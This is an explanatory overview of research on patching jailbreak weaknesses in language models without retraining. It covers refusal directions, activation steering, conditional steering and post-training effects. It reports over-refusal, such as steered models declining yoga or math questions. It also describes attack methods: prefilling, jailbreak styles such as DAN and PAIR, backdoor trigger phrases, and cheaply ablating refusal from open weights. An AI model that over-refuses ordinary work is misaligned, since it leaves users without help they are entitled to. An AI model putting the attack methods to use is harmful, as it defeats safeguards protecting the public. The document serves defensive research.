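# Can behavioral holes in a language model be patched without retraining it?

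## What is a behavioral hole, and what would count as patching it?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions on making a nerve agent. The training usually works, but people keep finding inputs on which it fails. Retraining the model after each discovery is slow and expensive, but if the developer leaves a failure alone, anyone who hears of it can use it. A developer would therefore like a patch, which is a change aimed at that one failure that costs far less than retraining. Software companies routinely release patches, but whether language models can be fixed in a similar way depends a good deal on where their behavior comes from.

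### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives, mixing in information from the other tokens in the text. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. In Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta that researchers often use, each token has a list of about 4,000 numbers at each of 32 layers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

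The weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its output. Llama-2-7B has about seven billion of them. They stay the same across conversations until somebody changes them, while activations differ for every text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training in which developers set a model's weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model can draw on a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Refusal comes from post-training, a series of much smaller training runs on the same weights. Training an existing model further in this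 way is called fine-tuning. Developers train the model on sample answers, then have people rate its own answers and reward it for the ones they like, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For example, people give good ratings to answers that decline to explain how to build a bomb. In adversarial training, developers also collect attacks that have worked and train the model to refuse them.

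A model's tendency to refuse comes from the same weights as everything else it does, not from a rule someone wrote. Researchers have, however, found a direction in its activations, called the refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ. Post-training also seems to leave most of the model's dangerous knowledge in place, since attackers who get past the refusal can still extract some of it.

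### Jailbreaks and holes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several that have worked: writing the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili or another language that is rare in the training data, opening with invented examples in which a chatbot answers harmful questions, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but people keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models.

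A behavioral hole is a kind of input on which a model reliably behaves in a way its developer meant to rule out. A successful jailbreak shows that a hole exists, but not how wide it is. If a bomb-making request succeeds in Swahili, the hole might include every harmful request in Swahili, only those about explosives, or requests in any of a hundred rare languages. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sorts jailbreaks by roughly this kind of width in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A minor jailbreak produces answers that are very unlikely to do harm, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

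The comparison with software bugs is imperfect. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that common software vulnerabilities come from specific, isolated mistakes, such as a program that accepts input without checking it. An engineer can read the code, find the faulty line and often fix it with a small change. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and it is often hard to say why a model failed. Many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. The standard example is the subtly altered image that fools an image classifier, a problem on which more than a decade of study has brought little progress. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such a weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance. They concede that ordinary computing has unpatchable flaws too, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry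 manages Spectre by blocking known exploits and making new ones harder to develop, which is probably a better model for jailbreaks than the one-line bug fix.

There is some direct evidence that a behavioral hole can include some wordings of a harmful request and exclude others with the same intent. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 cases in which a model gave usable help with a harmful request, fifty for each of eight freely downloadable models. For four of the models, it also generated 19 harmful variants of each failing prompt, using paraphrases, French and Spanish translations, changes of punctuation and capitals, and misspellings. With no patch, the models already refused between 18% and 40% of the prompts in these sets, with Qwen2.5-3B at the upper end. The exact percentages are uncertain because the models are small and a classifier did the scoring (it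 agreed with human annotators about 93% of the time).

Holes also differ from model to model. Of the 309 distinct prompts behind the 400 cases, 241 appear for only one model. That count somewhat overstates the difference, because Canesse and colleagues cut each model's list to fifty, and a prompt on one model's list could have narrowly missed the lists for others.

Sometimes the reported prompt is misleading about the cause. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose fine-tuning data an attacker has poisoned so that they stop refusing harmful requests whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, such as "Current year: 2026". A user might report that such a model explained how to hunt endangered jaguars. Training the model to refuse questions about jaguar hunting would fix that answer, but the phrase would still disable refusals on every other topic.

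### What a developer can change

The least invasive fixes change only the prompt. A company can put a line such as "Generate safe responses" before every conversation. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested this as a baseline in *Patching LLMs Like Software* and found that it helped only a little. They proposed a learned prefix of fifty artificial tokens placed before the user's text. A short training run adjusts the numbers that represent these tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

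Steering acts on the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector to them. The developer can compute the vector by comparing the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. The weights never change, so switching the steering off restores the original model exactly. (Canesse and colleagues call this activation patching, a name that other researchers use for something else.)

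A weight edit is a computed change to a few weight matrices, made without ordinary training. Researchers developed the best-known editing methods to correct single facts, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such local changes can repair a broad failure to refuse.

Targeted fine-tuning is a short training run aimed at one behavior. Often it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small component whose output the model adds to that of its own layers. Gao and colleagues repaired their poisoned models this way with 300 examples and four graphics processors. Unlearning also uses further training, but it more ambitiously aims to remove a body of knowledge or an ability from the model, so that even a successful jailbreak could not elicit it.

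A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them, but it leaves the hole in the original model. In June 2026, Anthropic closed a reported gap in Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier, which also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

| What changes | Typical fix | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Written instruction | A few extra tokens per request |
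| The prompt | Learned prefix | 1.7 hours of training and 2.5% more computation in use, for Llama-2-7B (Arif and colleagues) |
| The activations | Steering | Some example prompts to compute the vector, then a small calculation at each token |
| A few weights | Weight edit | A calculation over a few matrices |
| A small added component | Adapter | 2.0 to 2.3 hours of training and 22 to 24% more computation in use, for Llama-2-7B (Arif and colleagues) |
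| An outside filter | Safety classifier | Training a smaller model, then extra computation on every request |
| The whole model | New training from scratch | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since Llama-2-7B is much smaller than a leading system, and an adapter for a leading system would take longer to train. But the gap between the rows is wide enough that this hardly matters. An intermediate option is to keep the base model and repeat the post-training, which takes much less computing than pre-training but a lot of human labor.

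### How to tell whether a patch worked

A patch has to stop variants of a reported prompt, because blocking only the exact wording is easy and proves little. The result can depend on whether the test is static or adaptive. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, perhaps the original prompt and its paraphrases. An adaptive test lets the attacker see how the defense responds and adjust to it, which is closer to what a determined person would do.

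The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. A second measure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In an invented example, a tester sends a model 200 attacks and gets harmful answers to 60, an attack success rate of 30%. After the patch, the model answers 6, or 3%. The tester also sends 200 harmless requests, of which the original model refuses 4 (2%) and the patched model refuses 30 (15%). The attack success rate alone shows a large improvement but doesn't measure the increase in over-refusal.

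The second pair can easily outweigh it, because harmless requests are far more common. If a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, the patch in the example prevents 270 harmful answers. If over-refusal rose by the same 13 points across all traffic, the service would also refuse about 130,000 more harmless requests a day. The increase in real traffic would be smaller, because testers choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For each failing prompt, Canesse and colleagues generate five harmless requests with the same structure and five that reuse its alarming words, and a good patch doesn't change how the model handles either kind. For a question about building a bomb at home, these might include a question about building a birdhouse at home and one about how the army disposes of old bombs.

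Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because researchers disagree on what counts as a success. Arif and colleagues sent 320 harmful requests and counted every answer that a classifier judged unsafe. For poisoned models, Gao and colleagues also require that the unsafe answer follow the instruction in the request, which gives lower rates for the same model. The number of attempts matters even more. According to a late-2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce this result, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52. A patch that looks strong on single attempts may therefore be weak against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

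It would be unfair to require a patch to reduce the failure rate to zero. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it was contesting an order against its own product that day, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had no such stake, also found that attackers consistently develop new attacks that work. Since full retraining leaves holes too, it makes more sense to judge a patch by how it compares with a retrained model, given that the patch costs a small fraction as much.

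A patch also has to last. It may work at release and then fail when someone trains the model further, whether or not they mean to undo it.

### Prompts or weights

How long a patch lasts depends mostly on what the attacker can access. Someone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface can only send prompts, so they cannot delete a learned prefix, switch off the steering or remove the classifier. The company can watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and roll out a new fix to everybody at once. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data from Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks. An imperfect patch can be good enough here, because every failed attempt takes effort and may expose the attacker.

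Patches are much easier to remove from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the prefix, the steering vector or the classifier. Weight edits and fine-tuning are part of the downloaded model, but the attacker can reverse them with further training. Ordinary users may do the same by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a later fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which keeps the danger mainly to well-resourced groups. However, any such group can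 share a version with the patches removed.

Some cases fall in between. A few companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, so customers can change the model's behavior without having its weights. This fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, but the company still controls any filter outside the model.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to be the most durable protection against people who hold the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ranks this filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses that developers add after training. But filtering has to happen before pre-training, so a developer who wants it for an existing model has to train that model again.

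## Where in the model does refusal sit?

A developer can steer a model toward refusing, or edit the weights behind its refusals, only if some identifiable part of the computation controls refusal. Most internal patches rely on a 2024 finding that refusal has a much simpler mechanism than it might have had. Refusals about bombs, fraud and malware could each have depended on a different, complicated set of features.

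### One direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat software inserts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's text and the model's answer. The researchers recorded the activations at these markers, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. They then computed

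r = a − b

where a is the average activation on the harmful instructions and b is the average on the harmless ones. Each layer and marker position gives a different candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusals and that removing it barely affected harmless prompts. In Llama-3 8B, the best candidate came from layer 12 of 32.

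Dividing r by its own length gives u, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The projection of an activation x onto this direction, written u · x, measures how far x extends along it. There are two basic operations:

- Removal: x′ = x − (u · x)u, at every layer and every token.
- Addition: x′ = x + r, at every token but only in one layer.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful requests average (5, 3) and harmless ones average (1, 0), then r is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). A request for bomb-making instructions has the activation (6, 2), and its projection onto u is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. That is close to the harmful average, which projects to 5.8, and far from the harmless average, which projects to 0.8. Removal subtracts 6u, or (4.8, 3.6), which reduces the projection to zero and leaves (1.2, −1.6), the part of the activation at right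 angles to u. A question about yoga has the activation (0, 1) and a projection of 0.6. Adding r moves it to (4, 4), with a projection of 5.6, so it now looks like a harmful request.

Real models behaved much like this. When Arditi and colleagues added r, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. They also built the removal of r into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it while the model runs, and sent the edited models 159 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B and from 8.5% to 78.0% for Qwen 72B. For Llama-2 7B, it rose from 0% to only 22.6% with the default system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe, but was 79.9% without that prompt.

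The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points.

Together, the two operations are good evidence that the direction causes refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. They don't show that it is the only direction that does so, or that it represents refusal rather than harm or danger. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction.

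### Several directions

Averaging finds only one vector per layer and position. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for others in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing these vectors lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than removing the averaged ones.

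They then looked for sets of vectors at right angles to each other whose mixtures, in any non-negative amounts, also control refusal. These mixtures fill a region called a cone. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

The five directions could still act through the same mechanism despite being at right angles, because later layers mix them. Removing one direction at an early layer often reduced the activations' alignment with another at later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one left the alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the averaged direction alone. This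 is fairly strong evidence for separate mechanisms, though the researchers optimized every direction toward the same target answers and cannot rule out that they missed other regions.

The extra directions may matter more for attacks than for steering. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each category has its own direction, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper proposes that the categories share a core of refusal features, and that the features specific to each category mostly affect the style of the refusal. A developer who just wants more refusals could then use almost any of the directions, but an attacker also has more than one to target. Wollschläger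 and colleagues generated suffixes (strings added to the end of a prompt) that suppressed one of their independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so subtracting averages can mix harmfulness with refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

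How the activations clustered depended on the token. At the last token of the user's instruction, they clustered by whether the request was harmful, so activations for a harmful request that the model went on to answer were still close to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker before the answer, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, and activations for the same request were close to those for harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and compared it with the refusal direction from the later one.

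Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question to each harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

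In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader reasonably objected that answering "No" is not refusing to answer, so the supposed refusal direction might only promote negative-sounding words. The reply was that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may work in a shallow way by eliciting the tokens with which refusals begin. This makes the refusal direction less interesting as a concept, but it supports the claim that judging harm is separate from refusing.

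Later work supports this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so these two are nearly unrelated. Some researchers now avoid mixing harm and refusal when they compute the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics, subtracts the average over prompts the model did not refuse from the average over prompts it did, instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

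The separation is useful for defense because the harm signal seems to be the more robust of the two. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm signal hardly changed. When they used the signal as a detector on Qwen2, it caught 75% of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, caught 17.8%.

### What a jailbreak does to the activations

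On the simplest account, a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request toward those of harmless ones. In the two-number example, a successful jailbreak would lower the bomb request's projection from 6 to about 1, and the model would then answer the request.

Arditi and colleagues observed this in Qwen 1.8B. They added either a suffix optimized to defeat refusal or a random string of the same length to 128 harmful instructions. The activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction when the string was random, but looked much like those of harmless requests when the optimized suffix was used. They traced part of the change to eight attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads normally draw on the harmful instruction and contribute heavily to the refusal direction, but they drew on the optimized suffix instead when it was present.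 This evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B along both directions, first at the end of the prompt and then over the opening of the answer. The attacks were DAN, which prompts the model to play a persona without rules; PAIR, which rewords the request until it works; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code.

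| Attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

Only CodeAttack fits the simple account well. DAN leaves the harm signal intact and suppresses the refusal signal, as Zhao and colleagues had found for some jailbreaks. PAIR is harder to explain, since the model answers despite a high refusal signal. The signals were measured during successful attacks, without changing one at a time, so the results don't prove that a low harm or refusal signal made each attack succeed. Chua and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B.

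The last column is more encouraging because it shows that the harm signal returns while the model is writing the harmful answer, even when it was low at the end of the prompt. By then, though, the model usually carries on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also finds that the signal gets clearer further into an answer. The signal is easiest to read when the markers that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of the answer and the activations are checked there. A patch could therefore act after the answer has begun.

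### The first few words

Once a harmful answer has begun, models carry on partly because of how developers train them to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. Using 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

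Starting a base model's answers with a refusal can prevent most of the harmful ones. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

The weakness follows from how a model builds up an answer:

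P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training reduces the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the product is tiny and the model looks safe in testing. But an attacker who can supply the first token faces only the second factor. This is called prefilling, and anyone running an open-weight model can do it. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 42.1% after prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% after forty. Shallow training is also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and the early tokens changed most.

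Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training examples. People who write sample refusals don't naturally begin them with harmful text, such as part of a bomb recipe. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, ordinary training keeps changing the model's predictions for early tokens and leaves those for later tokens close to the base model's.

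Training on different examples can help a model refuse even after an answer has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 artificial answers, many of which begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary harmless ones. The success rate of attacks with forty prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. For attacks with optimized suffixes, it fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. A measure of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

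Several 2026 methods also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training at tokens 20 to 100, averaged over three models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports changes that persist throughout responses to harmful requests, with little change in responses to general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before committing to an answer. The effect of its training is spread over the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades. Standard training commonly produces shallow refusal, but other training methods can avoid it.

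Refusal is harder to locate in reasoning models, because they write out a long chain of thought before answering and so have two starting points, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), their late layers strongly favor starting the reasoning with a word like "Okay", whether or not the model ends up giving a harmful answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that in poorly aligned reasoning models the refusal signal stays high during the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-thinking show little or no drop. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) restarts the same chain of thought from successive sentences and shows that the content of the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. A patch that acts only at the end of the prompt could easily act too early for reasoning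 models.

The repetitive openings may even be why refusal has such a compact direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. If every training refusal starts with the same token, each example pushes the activations just before the answer in a similar way. Labunets measures the variety of openings by their stable rank, which here equals 1 divided by the share of the most common first token. It is 1 if all refusals start with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. Fine-tuning with more varied openings spread refusal over more directions, and removing a single direction then worked less well. This may not hold in larger models.

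### How post-training shapes refusal

If repeated openings matter, the training method might too. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by using three methods to train base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

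Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, followed by the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
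| Preference pairs (ORPO) | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO stopped the most attacks in all three models, but it also refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Some of its advantage could come from the data. The imitation methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO needed paired answers and used a different set of 11,179.

To find the components responsible for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues copied activations from a run on a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one, one component at a time, and measured how far the model moved from refusing to answering. This is what most researchers mean by activation patching. A score of 1 means that swapping one component changes the behavior completely, and a negative score means that the component works against refusal. In Llama trained by imitation, the most influential component was an attention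 head in layer 30, with a score of −0.33. With reasoning added, it was an MLP, a block that processes each token separately, with a score of +0.90. Gemma trained by imitation or ORPO had no dominant component, and all the components tested scored between +0.24 and +0.47.

These differences affected steering. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering toward refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was largest reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, while steering at the layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal reduced it by only 5.8 points. For Qwen trained by imitation, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Gemma's score on a 200-question knowledge test stayed steady, but Llama's fell from 35.5% to 16.5% under mild steering and to zero at twice the strength. Llama's starting score was already poor, since guessing gets 25% on a four-option test, but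 zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Steering single attention heads failed in both Llama and Gemma.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tried gives a model all three properties they want: refusal spread over many components, safety that can be strengthened without losing ability, and behavior that can be corrected with small local changes. The models are small, and 7% of harmless prompts changed from refused to answered between two runs of one Gemma model, so the finer differences may not hold up, though the large ones between Llama and Gemma probably will. A developer can't assume that a vector that works well in one model will be safe in another.

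### Easy to strengthen, easy to weaken

A compact mechanism lets a developer strengthen refusal with one vector, a few hundred example prompts and no training. An attacker who has the weights can remove refusal just as easily. Arditi and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, without using any examples of harmful answers. An attacker who can only send prompts can get a similar effect by adding an optimized suffix.

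Spreading refusal over more directions should make it harder to remove, as Labunets found, but one added vector would then probably strengthen less of it. The vector also pushes toward refusal whether or not the request is harmful, so a good patch needs some signal of harm to determine when to add it. For attacks like PAIR and CodeAttack, that signal is weak until the model has started to answer. The developer can add the vector for every request and accept more over-refusal, or wait for the signal and try to stop an answer that has already begun.

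## Can steering the model while it runs close the hole?

The simplest way to steer a model is activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. They computed vectors from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and added these vectors to a model's activations to change the sentiment or topic of its text. Other researchers then used the same technique to make models refuse.

### One vector for every request

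Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, build a refusal vector in four steps:

1. Take 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter". Attach 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"). All the combinations make 10,000 contrasting pairs.
2. Run the model on both halves of each pair and average its activations over the tokens of the opening, separately at each layer.
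3. At each layer, find the direction along which these averages vary most. This gives the steering vector v for that layer. (Many researchers instead subtract one average from the other, as Arditi and colleagues did.)
4. Choose by trial which layers to steer and how strongly. If the strength α is too low, the model still answers. If it is too high, the text stops making sense.

The instructions are ordinary ones and are the same in both halves, so v should capture refusal without mixing in harmfulness. While the model runs, the software changes the activation h at each chosen layer:

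h ← h + αv

The trouble is that this treats all requests alike. Let u be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The projection of the steered activation onto it is

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The last term doesn't depend on h, so every request moves toward refusal by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection is above 3, and a jailbreak has lowered a bomb-making request to 1. To make the model refuse that request, the developer has to add more than 2. A harmless question about birdhouses that started at 1.5 then ends up above 3.5, and the model refuses it as well. No value of α can block the bomb-making request without also blocking the birdhouse question, because the birdhouse question started closer to refusal.

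Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, measured the damage from steering in three open-weight models. When they added a refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B on every request, the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 50.6% to zero. But the share of harmless prompts it answered also fell, from 92.4% to 4.0%, on XSTest, a set of 250 questions that look dangerous but aren't, such as "How to kill a python process?" The steered Llama also declined to summarize the plot of the TV series *Breaking Bad*. Steering reduced Gemma-2-9B's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 79% to zero.

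### Steering only on a trigger

Lee and colleagues proposed conditional activation steering, or CAST, to avoid this. It adds the refusal vector only when the activations resemble those of harmful requests:

h ← h + f(s) · α · v

Here s measures how closely h lines up with another vector, c, called the condition vector. The function f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. To get s, the software projects h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and its projection. Suppose c is (1, 0) and θ is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0), so s is 3/5, or 0.6, and the software adds the refusal vector. An activation of (5, 12) gives 5/13, or 0.38, and stays as it is. (The real version also passes the projection through a function that compresses large values.)

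To find c, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random ordinary instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and again took the direction of greatest variation. They then used a program to test different layers and thresholds. The program also tested the reverse comparison, because in some layers the harmful requests fall below the threshold.

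A developer can make the condition much narrower than "harmful". Lee and colleagues built rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or adult content", with a separate condition vector and threshold for each topic. They also built a rule that makes the model refuse everything except questions about legal advice. This helps with patching because a developer who knows which topic a hole concerns can steer the model only on that topic.

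In Lee and colleagues' tests, always-on steering made models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, while CAST mostly limited the refusals to harmful ones. For example, a small Qwen model with always-on steering refused to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST it answered, although it gave the European Union as one of the countries. (Canesse and colleagues later compared the two methods independently, using the same refusal vector for both so that only the condition differed.)

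These were static tests on plain harmful requests, and jailbreaks are harder to detect. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on seven kinds of jailbreak and found that it lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 58.6% to 58.0%. They argue that CAST can tell plain harmful requests from harmless ones, but that jailbreaks look too much like the harmless ones to trigger it. Timing may also matter. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reran CAST with its official code, CAST checks for harm only while the model processes the prompt. It could easily miss an attack like CodeAttack, whose harm signal is low until the answer has begun.

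CAST can also trigger when it shouldn't. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, all three models with CAST got every math problem wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the math problems had condition values on the harmful side of the threshold. Another team found that a model with CAST refused to work out how many grams of potato chips fit into a daily calorie target, on the grounds that the food could cause harm.

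### Setting the strength for each request

Zhao, Guo and colleagues replaced the on/off switch with a strength that depends on the request. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal, but AdaSteer uses the same distinction.) The formula has two terms:

h ← h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The vector v₁ pushes toward refusal and v₂ pushes toward answering. Their strengths, λ₁ and λ₂, depend on where the request lies along two directions. The refusal direction runs from the average harmful request that the model answers to the average harmful request that it refuses. The harmfulness direction starts at the same point but runs to the average harmless request that the model answers, so a higher position means a safer request. If p₁ and p₂ are a request's positions along them, then

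λ₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

within upper and lower limits that keep the text coherent.

To fit the first line, the researchers took harmful requests that the model had answered and steered the model at different strengths to find how much steering each request needed to produce a refusal. Requests further from refusal needed stronger steering, and the relationship was roughly linear. This fit needed only 5 to 15 harmful examples for each model. They fitted the second line the same way, using harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. They then adjusted both lines on a validation set that included four popular jailbreak prompts, none of which they used in the final tests.

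The average values for Llama-3.1-8B show why two directions help. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, GCG searches for a suffix that stops the model from refusing, and AlpacaEval is a set of everyday requests.

| Requests | Position along refusal direction | Push toward refusal (λ₁) | Position along harmfulness direction | Push toward answering (λ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
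| AutoDAN | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| XSTest (harmless) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
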